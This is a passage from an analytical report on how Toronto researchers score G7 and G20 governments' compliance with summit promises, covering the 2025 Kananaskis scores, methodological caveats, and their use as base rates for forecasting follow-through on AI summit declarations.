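# Follow-through on G7 and G20 summit commitments, and what it says about AI summit declarations

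## How a leaders' promise becomes a compliance score

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal forums where government leaders meet about once a year. The G7 has held summits since 1975, and its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil and, since 2023, the African Union. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, during the financial crisis. At each summit, the leaders publish declarations containing promises. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, counted 148 promises from the G7 meeting at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, counted 174 from the G20 meeting in Brazil in November 2024.

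Summit promises are not law, and no court can hold a government to a communiqué. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which the University of Toronto's scorers follow, classes the G7 and G20 as political, "soft law" institutions. A leader who breaks a summit promise risks little beyond some damage to their reputation, so how often governments keep these promises is an open question.

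Two research groups in Toronto track whether leaders follow through on their summit commitments. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals that dates from 1987, has published a report on follow-through every year since 1996. The G20 Research Group has done the same for G20 summits since the first one in 2008. Volunteers produce the G7 reports without direct funding. Politicians quote the results. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, cited a Toronto compliance rate of about 80% at the close of the 2015 summit, in a speech that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen reprint on their title page.

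A forecaster can estimate whether governments will carry out a new declaration, such as one from the AI summits held since 2023, by starting from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the forecast event occurred. The set of cases the forecaster chooses as comparable is called the reference class.

The Toronto scores are the largest existing dataset that might supply such a base rate. Whether they can depends on what a score of, say, 80% means, and the easiest way to find out is to follow one promise through the scoring. At Kananaskis, the leaders adopted a statement on quantum technologies, which are computers, sensors and communications that exploit quantum physics. They promised to support initiatives, exchange best practices and promote workforce policies that would give people the skills for quantum-sector jobs. They specifically mentioned women and "communities left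 behind by globalization", and named apprenticeships, science and computing education, and mentorship as means.

### Finding the commitments

Coders first comb the summit documents for commitments. The Global Governance Program defines a commitment as a public, collectively agreed statement of intent that passes five tests:

- **Discreteness.** Each separate goal, or each separate instrument, counts once. An instrument is an action that a government controls, such as a budget. An outcome is a result that it only influences, such as growth.
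- **Precision.** A coder must be able to identify and measure the instrument or the outcome. "Growth" passes, because economists measure it by gross domestic product. "Peace" and "prosperity" on their own are usually too general.
- **Political binding.** The verb must oblige the members to do something, or to keep doing it.
- **Future orientation.** Praise for past action does not count. A renewed pledge does, on the assumption that promises lapse or dwindle unless leaders repeat them.
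- **"We-ness".** The members must bind themselves, or an institution that they control. "The World Bank should" is a G7 commitment; "developing countries should" is not.

Most of the work on the third test is sorting verbs. *Will*, *commit*, *agree*, *pledge*, *promise*, *intend to* and *continue to* make a commitment. *Welcome*, *urge*, *note*, *condemn* and *recognize the importance* do not. In between are *encourage*, *promote*, *support*, *stand ready to* and *should*, which count or fail to count according to context. Two of the three verbs in the quantum promise, *support* and *promote*, come from this middle group. (The program also grades verbs as high- or low-binding, to test whether stronger wording goes with better follow-through.)

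The tests leave considerable room for judgement. As a rule, coders split a sentence joined by "and" into two commitments unless the halves are very similar. The G7 leaders wrote that they were determined to "enhance border management and enforcement and dismantle the transnational organized crime groups" behind smuggling and trafficking, and the coders scored this as two commitments. But they counted the quantum promise as one, although it has three verbs and a list of means. They also scored a line in which the leaders reiterated their commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East, which comes close to the kind of general outcome that the second test is meant to exclude. Published totals for Kananaskis also differ, with 148 commitments in the final report and 150 in *G7 France* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026).

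### Choosing what to score

Scoring takes a lot of work. The final report on Kananaskis covers 20 commitments in 671 pages, and the one on Rio covers 13 in 1,554 pages. So the groups score only selected "priority commitments", as many each year as their analysts and the available information allow.

Under the primary criteria, selectors look for promises that mattered at the summit and in the world. The selection should include at least two promises from each of the summit's main themes and at least one from each document that contains any, and it should cover economic, social and security matters. Two secondary criteria directly affect how the scores can be used as a base rate. Selectors may prefer promises on which members can make measurable progress within a year, and promises for which reliable information is available. The last criterion is whether experts in the host country consider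 a promise significant.

The Global Governance Program acknowledges that the priority commitments it scores are not a random sample, though it aims for a representative one. Their average score therefore describes promises that somebody judged to be doable and checkable within about twelve months. It is unclear how much this selection raises governments' scores. Doable promises should score higher than the rest, but checkable ones might score lower, since a vague promise is hard to break. The first effect is probably larger, but only scoring a random sample from a summit's full list of commitments would settle it.

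### Setting the bar

Next, a lead analyst breaks the text into parts, defines its terms and writes down what a government must do to earn each score. The three-point scale simplifies the continuous score that the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used for the early summits. For the quantum promise, the analysts counted nine elements: two target groups, three kinds of action (supporting initiatives, exchanging best practices and promoting workforce policies) and four skill areas (apprenticeships, science and computing education, mentorship and quantum skills).

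| Score | As a percentage | General meaning | What the quantum promise required |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100% | Full or nearly full compliance | Both target groups; at least three strong actions of at least two kinds; at least three skill areas |
| 0 | 50% | Partial compliance or work in progress | At least one target group; at least two strong or three weak actions of at least two kinds; at least one skill area |
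| −1 | 0% | No progress, or action against the promise | No target group, or at most two weak actions of a single kind, or no skill area, or contrary action |

Strong actions would include substantial funding for a national quantum training programme or a law that widens access to science education. Weak actions include a conference that leads to nothing new or a national plan without funding or institutional backing.

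These thresholds are less exact than they look. In the chapter's explanatory text, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen define partial compliance as one strong action and two skill areas, but the scoring table requires two strong actions and one skill area. A larger oddity is that, read literally, the table would let a government earn +1, the top score, on a promise about quantum jobs without doing anything about quantum. Full marks require three of four skill areas, and quantum skills are only one of them.

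A zero can also mean several things. The government may have launched a programme but not finished it, a measure may have stalled outside the executive branch, or the constitution may forbid the national government to act.

### Gathering the evidence

Analysts then spend two to five months collecting public evidence, preferably online. They turn first to government press releases, then to material from international organisations, and then to articles from established news outlets. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the government the analyst is grading.

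The Global Governance Program counts many kinds of action towards compliance and ranks them. The lowest is official reaffirmation, in which a leader, minister or official refers to the promise in a speech or press release. Next come internal reviews and task forces, then money, then new programmes, regulations and laws. Analysts weigh all the actions together, and a speech counts towards compliance but rarely earns full marks by itself.

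The summit also does not have to be the reason for the action. The program asks for conscious new effort by governments, but in the same passage it allows that a government that fulfils a promise by chance may still comply, because the method does not require strict causality. Kirton and his colleagues warn that without detailed process-tracing, nobody can assume that a summit commitment fully caused the behaviour that matches it.

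Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen list 21 dated actions in support of Canada's +1 on the quantum promise. Only two concern quantum technology, and both are joint statements on cooperation, one with Denmark in November 2025 and one from a G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris in May 2026. The others include more than CAD35 million for accessibility works at workplaces and community spaces, and CAD871,262 for the Woman Abuse Council of Toronto to expand a scheme for survivors of intimate partner violence. Some of the others deal with training for disadvantaged groups, which is at least near the subject, but it is hard to believe that Ottawa would have done much less of this if the leaders had never mentioned quantum jobs. The +1 shows that Canadian policy was consistent with the promise, but it is very weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

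Other rules also tend to raise scores. When evidence is plentiful, an analyst may stop after about eight consistent actions from across the period, if they are enough for full compliance, and add a footnote that more exist. The Global Governance Program tells analysts to report contrary actions too when they give partial or negative scores, but its instruction for full scores doesn't include this requirement. A member that had already done everything before the summit gets +1 as long as it does not backtrack. For example, if the leaders pledge to ratify a treaty, members that ratified it years ago comply without doing anything new.

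By contrast, a member gets −1 if an analyst has exhausted the sources and found no evidence either way. This rule probably matters little for a government that issues many press releases, and more for G20 members about which less information is available. The program expects lower scores where information is incomplete. Wu and Kaur caution that a −1 does not necessarily mean unwillingness, since some policies take more than one cycle to carry out and measure. The groups also do not apply the rule uniformly. Under the report template, analysts leave out members for which data are unavailable, and Wu and Kaur's table has one such blank, for the African Union on a promise about World Bank finance.

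### From scores to a percentage

The remaining steps are arithmetic. The score for a commitment is the plain average over all members, in which Italy weighs as much as the United States. Because few readers are at home on a scale from −1 to +1, the groups convert the average S into a percentage P:

P = 50 × (S + 1)

The Global Governance Program gives an example from when the group was the G8 and included Russia. Seven of the nine members, counting the European Union, score +1, Russia scores 0 and Italy scores −1. The scores add up to 6, so the average is 6 ÷ 9 = +0.67. Adding 1 to the average and multiplying by 50 gives the percentage, 83.5%. For the quantum promise, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union received +1, and Italy and the United States received 0. The average was 6 ÷ 8 = +0.75, or 88% after rounding.

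Six of the eight governments (75%) complied fully with this commitment, and the other 13 points of its 88% score are half-credit for the two partial scores. In the program's example, seven of nine members (78%) complied fully, but the score is 83.5%. The gap grows with the number of partial scores. If every member complied only partially, the commitment would score 50%, the same as if half had complied fully and half had done nothing. To estimate the probability that a government fully keeps a promise, a forecaster has to count the +1s in the individual scores.

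### The one-year window

Scores cover the time from the end of one summit to the eve of the next, usually about a year. The analysts stop collecting evidence a little early so that the report can appear before the leaders meet again. For Kananaskis, the evidence covered 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. When a promise has a deadline several years away, the analysts work out how much a member should have done so far and score the member against that. Promises of money have separate rules.

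The group publishes two reports per G7 cycle. The interim report, introduced in 2002, covers actions up to around the turn of the year, when the presidency passes to the next host. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), published in March, covered actions up to 28 December 2025. The group treats the interim report as a first diagnosis and invites governments and others to send in anything it missed. The final report builds on the interim one, and scores can rise or fall between the two. The score for the quantum promise stayed at 88%, while the score for the promise on peace in the Middle East fell from 94% to 81%. The group can revise even final scores if new material turns up.

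A year is a short time for carrying out much of what leaders promise, because budgets and legislation run on national calendars and some commitments take longer. For comparison, the Global Governance Program cites the Polimeter, a project in which political scientists at Laval University in Quebec track the campaign promises of Canadian governments. The governments elected in 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2011 had fulfilled 33% of their pledges on average after one year, 64% after two and 72% by the end of their mandates. A count that stopped after the first year would therefore have put their follow-through at less than half its eventual level. The comparison with summit promises is loose, since parties write campaign pledges for a term of about four years.

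## Economic promises of the first fifteen summits, 1975 to 1989

Von Furstenberg and Daniels were the first researchers to score summit promises. Their *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992) scored 209 promises from the G7's first fifteen summits, using only the economic communiqués and only promises specific enough to quantify. They measured economic results, whereas Toronto's analysts look for government actions.

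Each score compares the change a country achieved with the change it promised:

score = change achieved ÷ change promised

Scores above 1 count as 1, and scores below −1 count as −1. Suppose a country promises to raise its growth rate by two percentage points, from 3% this year to 5% next year. If growth reaches 4%, the country has achieved half the promised increase and scores 0.5. If growth falls to 2%, the country scores −0.5 because growth has moved one point the wrong way. If growth stays at 3%, the country scores 0. The two economists did not adjust for bad luck, so an unforeseen recession lowers the score just as a broken promise would.

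| Subject | Promises | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| International trade | 7 | 0.758 |
| Energy | 25 | 0.668 |
| Economic growth | 18 | 0.432 |
| Composition of demand | 7 | 0.268 |
| Interest rates | 21 | 0.266 |
| Aid and schedules | 5 | 0.265 |
| Fiscal adjustment | 40 | 0.263 |
| Inflation | 84 | 0.222 |
| Exchange rates | 2 | −0.720 |
| **All promises** | **209** | **0.317** |

Promises to reduce inflation make up 40% of the total and were largely unfulfilled. Excluding them raises the average score to 0.381, and excluding the energy promises lowers it to 0.269. The high trade score is based on only seven promises, mostly about restraint by Japan. The exchange-rate score is based on two, which von Furstenberg and Daniels considered too few to draw conclusions from.

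Country averages ran from 0.239 for France to 0.411 for the United Kingdom, with Canada close behind at 0.391. Averages varied far more between summits, falling from 0.86 for Venice in 1987 to −0.45 for Toronto in 1988. Some of these summit averages cover very few promises (the economists could score only four from Tokyo in 1986), so one or two results could change them a lot.

### The test against zero credibility

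If the promises had no bearing on events, the scores should average about 0, and an average of 0.317 would be due to chance. Von Furstenberg and Daniels assumed that individual scores would in that case have a standard deviation of 1, the widest spread the scale allows around 0. They presumably chose this spread because a promise without ambition asks for almost no change, and dividing by a number close to zero pushes nearly every score to 1 or −1. Under these assumptions, the standard error of an average of N scores is 1/√(N − 1).

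An average passes the test if it is more than twice its standard error, or about 2.5 times for a group as small as seven. The average for all 209 promises is 0.317, with a standard error of 0.069, so it passes easily. No single country's average passes. Among the subjects, energy passes comfortably and inflation barely passes, with an average of 0.222 against a threshold of 0.220. Trade has the highest average but could not have passed, because with only seven promises its threshold is 1.02, which is above the scale's maximum.

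The test also treats the scores as independent, which they weren't. The seven economies went through the same oil shocks and recessions, and their inflation rates often moved together. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, reprint results from a slightly different version of the data, with 203 scores averaging 0.307. In that version, scoring countries jointly on inflation reduces the number of inflation scores from 80 to 12 and raises the overall average to 0.355. That average still passes the test, so the main result doesn't depend on counting the same fall in inflation several times.

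Passing the test means that economies tended to move in the promised direction. Leaders who expect inflation to fall can safely promise lower inflation, so the economies might have moved that way without any summit. Von Furstenberg and Daniels declined to say whether the leaders had influenced events or merely forecast them. Leaders made no promises about growth while the outlook was still poor because of the 1982–83 recession, which fits the forecasting explanation.

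In a follow-up study, which Kokotsis and Daniels summarise, the two economists compared the promises with forecasts that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made at about the same time. They rejected the joint hypothesis that the promises had neither ambition nor effect, and concluded that leaders had promised ambitiously and delivered a little. This makes it less likely that the promises were merely forecasts. But the joint hypothesis would be false even if only one half of it were, so the promises could have been ambitious and still had no effect. Kirchner (2016), in *The G20 and Global Governance*, cites a study of the 1975 to 1992 summits by the economist Mina Baliamoune, who found no evidence that summit announcements moved a range of economic and financial-market variables. Together, these studies provide weak evidence that early summits changed economic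 outcomes.

### Why 0.317 is not 66%

Toronto's percentage formula converts an average of 0.317 to 50 × (0.317 + 1) = 66%. Von Furstenberg and Daniels read the same average as "30 percent proof", and Kirchner calls it a compliance rate of only one-third. A reader who saw 66% and one-third separately would think they described different records.

The discrepancy arises because the two scales define zero differently. On von Furstenberg and Daniels's scale, 0 means that nothing changed, while on Toronto's it means partial compliance, and a government that does nothing gets −1. If none of the promised changes had happened, the 1975–89 record would average 0, which the formula would convert to 50%. The 66% is therefore meaningless as a measure of follow-through, and "about a third of the promised change" is much closer to what the economists measured.

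Shifting the zero would not make the two scales comparable, because von Furstenberg and Daniels score outcomes and the Toronto analysts score actions. If a government promised faster growth and passed a large stimulus package, but growth then fell from 3% to 2%, von Furstenberg and Daniels would give it −0.5, while a Toronto analyst might well give it +1. A government that made the same promise and did nothing during a boom would score high on the first scale and low on the second.

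The difference shows in how Toronto scored similar promises a few years later. At the 1996 summit, the leaders promised "credible fiscal consolidation programs, successful anti-inflationary policies". In the G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015), every member scores +1 for this, and the twelve macroeconomic commitments in the set average +0.71, or 86%. Governments may have become better at controlling deficits and inflation, but the change in method could easily account for most of the gap. Toronto's analysts have also given lower scores to some promises that name an outcome. According to *G7 France: The Évian Summit* (2026), a promise to restore growth to the level expected before the Covid-19 pandemic scored only 50%.

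The 209 promises include ten to adopt specific policy measures, mostly fiscal ones, which were under leaders' direct control. These averaged 0.278, against 0.319 for the rest. Kokotsis and Daniels take this as a sign that leaders find it as hard to adopt a policy as to predict its effects. Ten promises are too few to support that conclusion, but they also give no evidence that leaders did better on promises under their direct control.

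Neither 32% nor 66% is the share of promises that governments fully kept, which was at most about 50%. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.688, so some countries delivered everything they had promised and others went backwards, rather than each delivering a steady third. The 50% limit comes from Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory that limits the share of perfect scores in any set of numbers with a given average and spread. If every score had been exactly 1, 0 or −1, the published figures would imply that about 44% of the promises were fully kept, 43% led to no change and 13% went into reverse. The real scores included values in between, so this split is only an illustration.

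### Why leaders promise too much

Von Furstenberg and Daniels attribute the low scores to leaders mainly addressing their own voters. A bold promise appeals to voters at home, but falling short loses a leader some credibility, so politicians promise more until the expected loss offsets the appeal. Many have short time horizons, especially if they expect to face only one more election. Voters understand this and discount the promises. Even so, a leader who stopped exaggerating might be worse off, because it is usually safer to look active than to admit that a problem is beyond the government's control.

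Von Furstenberg (2008), in *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes*, argues that countries predictably promise somewhat more than anyone expects them to deliver, and that this is productive up to a point. He applied the idea to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for industrial countries. The amount of overpromising varies with countries' social and economic characteristics, so a regression can estimate it. Subtracting the estimate from the official target gives the outcome a well-informed observer should expect, and von Furstenberg would judge each country against this adjusted target.

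Suppose a country promises to cut emissions by 10%, and the regression predicts a 6% cut for countries like it. A 7% cut would miss the official target but exceed the prediction. A forecaster should therefore estimate how far governments usually fall short of such promises before judging whether one will meet its target. That requires a good number of past promises with measurable outcomes.

Other economists have reached a similar conclusion from theory. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) formally model environmental treaty negotiations between politicians facing re-election. The resulting treaties are more ambitious than they would be without electoral concerns, but weak, meaning governments might not fully carry them out. The model shows that the electoral explanation is coherent, but it doesn't test whether this is why G7 leaders overpromised.

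Some evidence suggests that leaders also pay attention to each other. The political scientist Quan Li reanalysed von Furstenberg and Daniels's data in 2001. *Explaining Compliance with G8 Financial and Development Commitments* (Kirton 2006) reports that Li found governments kept their promises on inflation better when their partners reciprocated, and less well under coalition or divided government and when uncertainty was greater. The result on reciprocity fits poorly with the view that leaders care about voters and hardly at all about their credibility with one another. However, a shared shock that moved inflation in several countries at once could produce some of the same pattern, and Li's findings cover only inflation.

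Leaders can also protect themselves by making promises that no one can measure. In *The G8 Leaders Declaration on the World Economy*, von Furstenberg (2009) found that "empty" commitments in the economic declaration from that year's summit in L'Aquila, Italy, greatly outnumbered those precise enough to evaluate. One of his examples is a commitment to "achieve fiscal sustainability in the medium run". The average of 0.317 therefore covers only the promises that could be checked numerically.

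### Environment and aid promises, 1988 to 1995

Ella Kokotsis, a Toronto researcher, shifted the measure from outcomes to actions in her doctoral study of the summits from 1988 to 1995. She scored Canada and the United States on each of 83 promises about climate change, biodiversity, developing-country debt and assistance to Russia. She chose these two countries, the least and the most powerful members of the G7, to see whether power affects compliance. She used the three-point scale that the Toronto group adopted for its reports from 1996 onward, so Toronto's percentage formula does make sense for her results.

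| | Promises | Average score | Toronto percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to Russia | 21 | 0.81 | 91% |
| Developing-country debt | 13 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Climate change | 34 | 0.34 | 67% |
| Biodiversity | 15 | −0.13 | 44% |
| Canada, all subjects | 83 | 0.53 | 77% |
| United States, all subjects | 83 | 0.34 | 67% |
| **Both countries, all subjects** | **83** | **0.43** | **72%** |

Kokotsis and Daniels also print these averages as percentages, so 0.43 appears as "43%". Readers of the older literature have to check which convention the writer used for a compliance percentage.

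Kokotsis attributes the differences mainly to institutions. Finance ministries, which handled debt and aid to Russia, had established routines for carrying out summit decisions and worked through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where G7 members are the major shareholders. Environment departments were younger and poorer, and they depended on United Nations agencies in which each country has one vote. Compliance with environmental commitments improved from 1992, when the Earth Summit took place in Rio de Janeiro and G7 environment ministers began to meet regularly.

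Canada had a permanent office to follow up on summits and the United States had none. A US official told Kokotsis that in Washington "the energy falls off dramatically post-summit". Such an office could plausibly improve follow-through, but a comparison of two countries cannot separate its effect from that of their other differences.

Kirton compares the three sets of scores in sequence. On the raw scale, they average 31% for 1975–89, 39% for Kokotsis's years and 46% for 1996–2005. His 39% differs from Kokotsis's 43% because he averages the yearly scores from 1989 on, so a year with few promises counts as much as a year with many. He acknowledges that the methods differ but sees a clear pattern of rising compliance. Kokotsis and Daniels had already warned that the first two sets cannot show whether compliance rose or fell, and their caution seems right. Between the first set and the second,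 the subjects changed, the number of countries scored fell from seven to two, and the scorers switched from measuring economic outcomes to judging what governments did.

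## The promises of the 2025 Kananaskis summit

The Toronto group still uses the three-point scale from Kokotsis's study, and its latest G7 results are for the Kananaskis summit. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen score 20 of the summit's 148 commitments in their final report of June 2026. The average score is +0.61, or 80%, up from 75% in the interim report.

This is low by recent standards. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave the previous summit 92% for compliance. The three summits before that all had final scores of 90% or higher.

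| Summit | Interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwall, 2021 | 85% | 90% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 85% | 90% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 91% | 96% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 88% | 92% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 75% | 80% |

Kananaskis's compliance score was close to the G7's long-run average. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt put that average, across all years and subjects, at 78%, two points below the Kananaskis score. A forecast based on the previous four summits would have been about 92%, which is 12 points too high. The long-run average may have come closer partly by luck, because it combines very different periods. On trade, for example, compliance averaged 52% for 1975–2003 and 78% for 2004–2024.

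### Why the score fell

Japan's average fell by 25 points between Apulia and Kananaskis, and those of France, Germany and Italy fell by 15 to 18 points. The United States does not explain the overall decline, since its average fell only from 75% to 73%.

Much of the drop seems to come from a change in what the leaders promised. Six of the Kananaskis commitments have a fairly close counterpart among the 20 that Rudolph and MacKellar scored for Apulia.

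| Subject | Apulia, 2024 | Kananaskis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Border management | 100% | 100% |
| Digital divides | 94% | 94% |
| Infrastructure in developing countries | 94% | 100% |
| Migrant smuggling and trafficking | 69% | 88% |
| Peace in the Middle East | 100% | 81% |
| Forests | 100% | 75% |
| **Average of these six** | **93%** | **90%** |
| **Average of the other 14** | **91%** | **76%** |

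The average fell by three points on the six matched subjects and by 15 on the rest. The other 14 Kananaskis promises include two on wildfires, which were the subject of a G7 communiqué for the first time. Both scored 69%. Two more, which scored 56% and 75%, concern transnational repression, in which governments threaten or attack their critics abroad. The matching is rough. For the Middle East, it pairs a promise about a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine with a much more general one about peace. Still, governments seem to have done nearly as well as before on familiar subjects and worse on newer ones.

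The selection of promises could also have lowered the Kananaskis score. The leaders made 653 commitments at Hiroshima, 469 at Apulia and 148 at Kananaskis. If selectors prefer doable promises, a longer list gives them more easy ones to choose from. A selection of 20 is 4% of the Apulia list but 14% of the Kananaskis list. The final scores for the three summits (96%, 92% and 80%) fall with the number of commitments, but three summits are far too few to establish a pattern.

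### Counting the individual scores

Behind the 80% are 160 individual scores, one for each of the eight members on each of the 20 commitments. Of these, 106 are +1, 45 are 0 and 9 are −1. The average is therefore (106 − 9) ÷ 160 = +0.61. The same scores give very different answers to the questions a forecaster might ask:

| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Did a given government at least partly keep a given promise? | 151 of 160 | 94% |
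| Did a given government fully keep a given promise? | 106 of 160 | 66% |
| Did all eight members at least partly keep a given promise? | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Did all eight members fully keep a given promise? | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The relevant rate is 94% for forecasting whether Germany will do something towards a new promise, and 20% for forecasting whether every signatory will do everything it promised. The headline 80% gives half-credit for partial compliance, so it doesn't measure how often either of these happens.

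A forecaster also can't work out how often all eight members will fully keep a promise by multiplying their average rate. If each government had an independent 66% chance of fully keeping each promise, all eight would do so only about 4% of the time. The real figure is five times higher because some promises are easy for everybody. All eight members fully kept the promises on biodiversity, quantum investment, border management and infrastructure, while none fully kept the one on minerals markets. The kind of promise may therefore be more useful to a forecaster than the average rate.

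The half-credit matters most for governments with many partial scores. Japan fully kept 7 of its 20 promises (35%), partly kept 12 and failed on one. Its average is 65%, which could be misread as meaning that it kept about two-thirds of its promises. The United Kingdom, at 90%, fully kept 16 and partly kept the other four.

The scores also depend on the length of the period assessed. At the end of December 2025, the interim scores were 92 full, 56 partial and 12 failures, so 58% were full, compared with 66% five months later. Between the two reports, 19 scores rose by one step and only one fell. The United States' score on peace in the Middle East went from +1 to −1, likely because of the US-led war against Iran, which Goheen and van Nieuwstadt list among the pressures on the next summit.

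Such reversals can affect more than one promise. After Apulia, the United States' average across all 20 commitments dropped from 95% in the interim report to 75% in the final one, and a new president took office between the two. A forecast based on a government's early follow-through should allow for a change of leadership before the deadline.

### Infrastructure, peace and minerals

Three of the Kananaskis promises show how loosely a score can be connected to what a reader would call keeping a promise.

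| | Canada | France | Germany | Italy | Japan | UK | US | EU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 100% |
| Peace in the Middle East | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 81% |
| Minerals markets | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31% |

On infrastructure, the leaders said they would "continue to work with emerging market and developing country partners" on projects such as economic corridors, which are transport and trade routes that countries develop together. The promise has no amount, deadline or named project, and it covers work that governments were already doing. The Prime Minister of Canada reported from the summit that the G7 had mobilised over $570 billion through its infrastructure partnership. With a programme of that size already under way, a government could keep the promise by continuing its existing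 work.

The equivalent promise from Apulia was more demanding, since it reaffirmed a target of up to $600 billion by 2027. It scored 94% because the United States received only partial credit. The Kananaskis version has no target and scored 100%. Two promises are too few to show that dropping the target raised the score, but the higher score doesn't mean that the G7 promised more and delivered it.

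The commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East is even vaguer. It comes from a statement on the conflict between Israel and Iran in which the G7 (2025) also urged a wider de-escalation, including a ceasefire in Gaza. Six members received full marks and the commitment scored 81%, although one G7 member led a war in the region during the period assessed. The analysts score actions, not outcomes, so a forecaster could not use the 81% to estimate the probability of peace.

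A promise this broad also gives analysts a lot of material. The final report's chapter on the Middle East is 69 pages long, the longest of the 20. The infrastructure chapter is 47 pages, and the one on minerals markets is the shortest at 16. Almost any diplomatic or humanitarian action in the region could plausibly count towards peace, but far fewer could count towards a specific plan for minerals.

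That plan is for critical minerals, the raw materials that industries such as battery-making and electronics depend on and that often come from only a few countries. The leaders promised a "roadmap" towards markets in which minerals must meet minimum standards. The roadmap was to set the criteria for those standards and make minerals easier to trace to their source. The leaders also promised to assess the effects on markets and to consult seven kinds of groups, from industry to Indigenous Peoples. In their G7 action plan, they told ministers to produce the roadmap before the end of 2025.

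The ministers met this deadline, publishing the G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) on 31 October. But no member received full marks, and three received −1. The eight scores add up to −3, so the average is −0.375, and 50 × (−0.375 + 1) gives 31%.

The roadmap partly explains these scores. In it, members say they will work together to develop the criteria, which postpones the most important part of the promise. That seems a good reason to withhold full marks. It is harder to see why France, Germany and Japan score −1 when the whole group issued the document. Presumably they score lower than the other members, who got 0, because of what each government did separately. Or the analysts may have found no evidence of action by those three, since there is little to find for so specific a promise.

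The G7 published a minerals roadmap by the end of 2025, but its minerals commitment received the lowest score of the 20 in the Toronto data. Publishing the roadmap was only one part of the commitment, so anyone using these scores as a base rate has to check whether the event they are forecasting is the one the analysts scored.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

The main objection to the compliance scores is that they don't show what would have happened without the summit. A government gets a +1 if it acts because its leader made a promise, but also if its leader promised the action because the government had already planned it.

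The scoring rules make the second case easy to reach. For the promise on quantum jobs, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen define "promote" so that supporting or renewing an old effort is enough. The evidence for Canada includes an extension of existing temporary increases in student grants and loans. The infrastructure promise raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it was explicitly a promise to continue existing work.

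The Toronto researchers, whose method does not address causation, largely accept the point. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen describe the scores as data that should "enable meaningful analysis of the impact" of the G7. On this view, measuring compliance comes first, and explaining it is a separate task. John Kirton, who directs the group, was similarly cautious about the Israel–Iran statement. On the day it appeared, he wrote that time would tell how much impact its commitments would have (G7 Research Group, 2025).

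This is a reasonable defence of the scores, but politicians don't always use them so carefully. When Merkel cited the 80% rate in 2015, she presented it as a measure of "which objectives of our G7 meetings we actually achieve". The scores support only the weaker claim that governments usually do things consistent with what their leaders promised.

The objection matters to an official deciding whether to spend months negotiating a promise, who needs to know whether the promise will change anything. The scores don't measure that. A forecaster who only wants to know whether governments will do what they promised can ignore the cause, as long as the new promises resemble the old ones. If G7 scores are high because leaders mostly promise what their governments already intend to do, the same rate will be too optimistic for a declaration that requires something new.

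Researchers could test the objection with the existing method by scoring each government's actions in the year before a summit against the promises it was about to make. If Canada would already have earned +1 on quantum jobs in 2024–25, the Kananaskis promise probably added little. Researchers could also study subjects that leaders drop. At Apulia, the leaders promised clean energy for developing countries and a largely carbon-free power sector by 2035, and both promises scored 94%. The Kananaskis documents contain no clean energy commitments, so scoring the same governments on the two Apulia promises for 2025–26 would show how much they do without a new pledge. The comparison would be imperfect, since leaders may drop a subject because they already plan to do less about it.

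### The other 128 promises

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored 20 of the 148 commitments and left the other 128, or 86%, unscored. The average for the whole summit could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if every government failed on all 128, to 97%, if every government fully complied with them. The 80% average for the 20 scored commitments reflects the whole summit only to the extent that those 20 resemble the rest.

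Even in a random sample of 20, the commitments' scores vary so widely, from 31% to 100%, that a 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 88%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the selectors did not choose at random.

One possible source of bias in the summit's average is that digital commitments are underrepresented among those scored. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt classify 47% of the Kananaskis commitments as concerning the digital economy, mostly AI and quantum technologies, but only six of the 20 scored commitments belong to that group. Those six averaged 91% in the final report, against 76% for the other 14. Weighting digital commitments at 47% would raise the summit's average from 80% to about 83%, so the uneven coverage makes little difference to it. However, about 64 digital commitments were not scored, and they make up half of all the unscored ones. These are probably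 the G7's closest equivalents to the promises in AI summit declarations.

The selectors' preference for promises that governments can carry out and analysts can check within a year is much harder to correct for, because the promises they passed over have no scores. If those 128 promises averaged 60%, the average for all 148 would be 63%.

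## The 2005 Gleneagles promise to raise aid

The Kananaskis scores depend on analysts' judgement, but anyone can check a promise about money against published accounts. At Gleneagles, Scotland, in July 2005, the leaders of what was then the G8 promised to raise official development assistance, the aid that governments give to developing countries. The OECD counts this aid every year, so its statistics show whether donors kept the promise and how well the Toronto scores tracked their progress.

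### What the leaders promised

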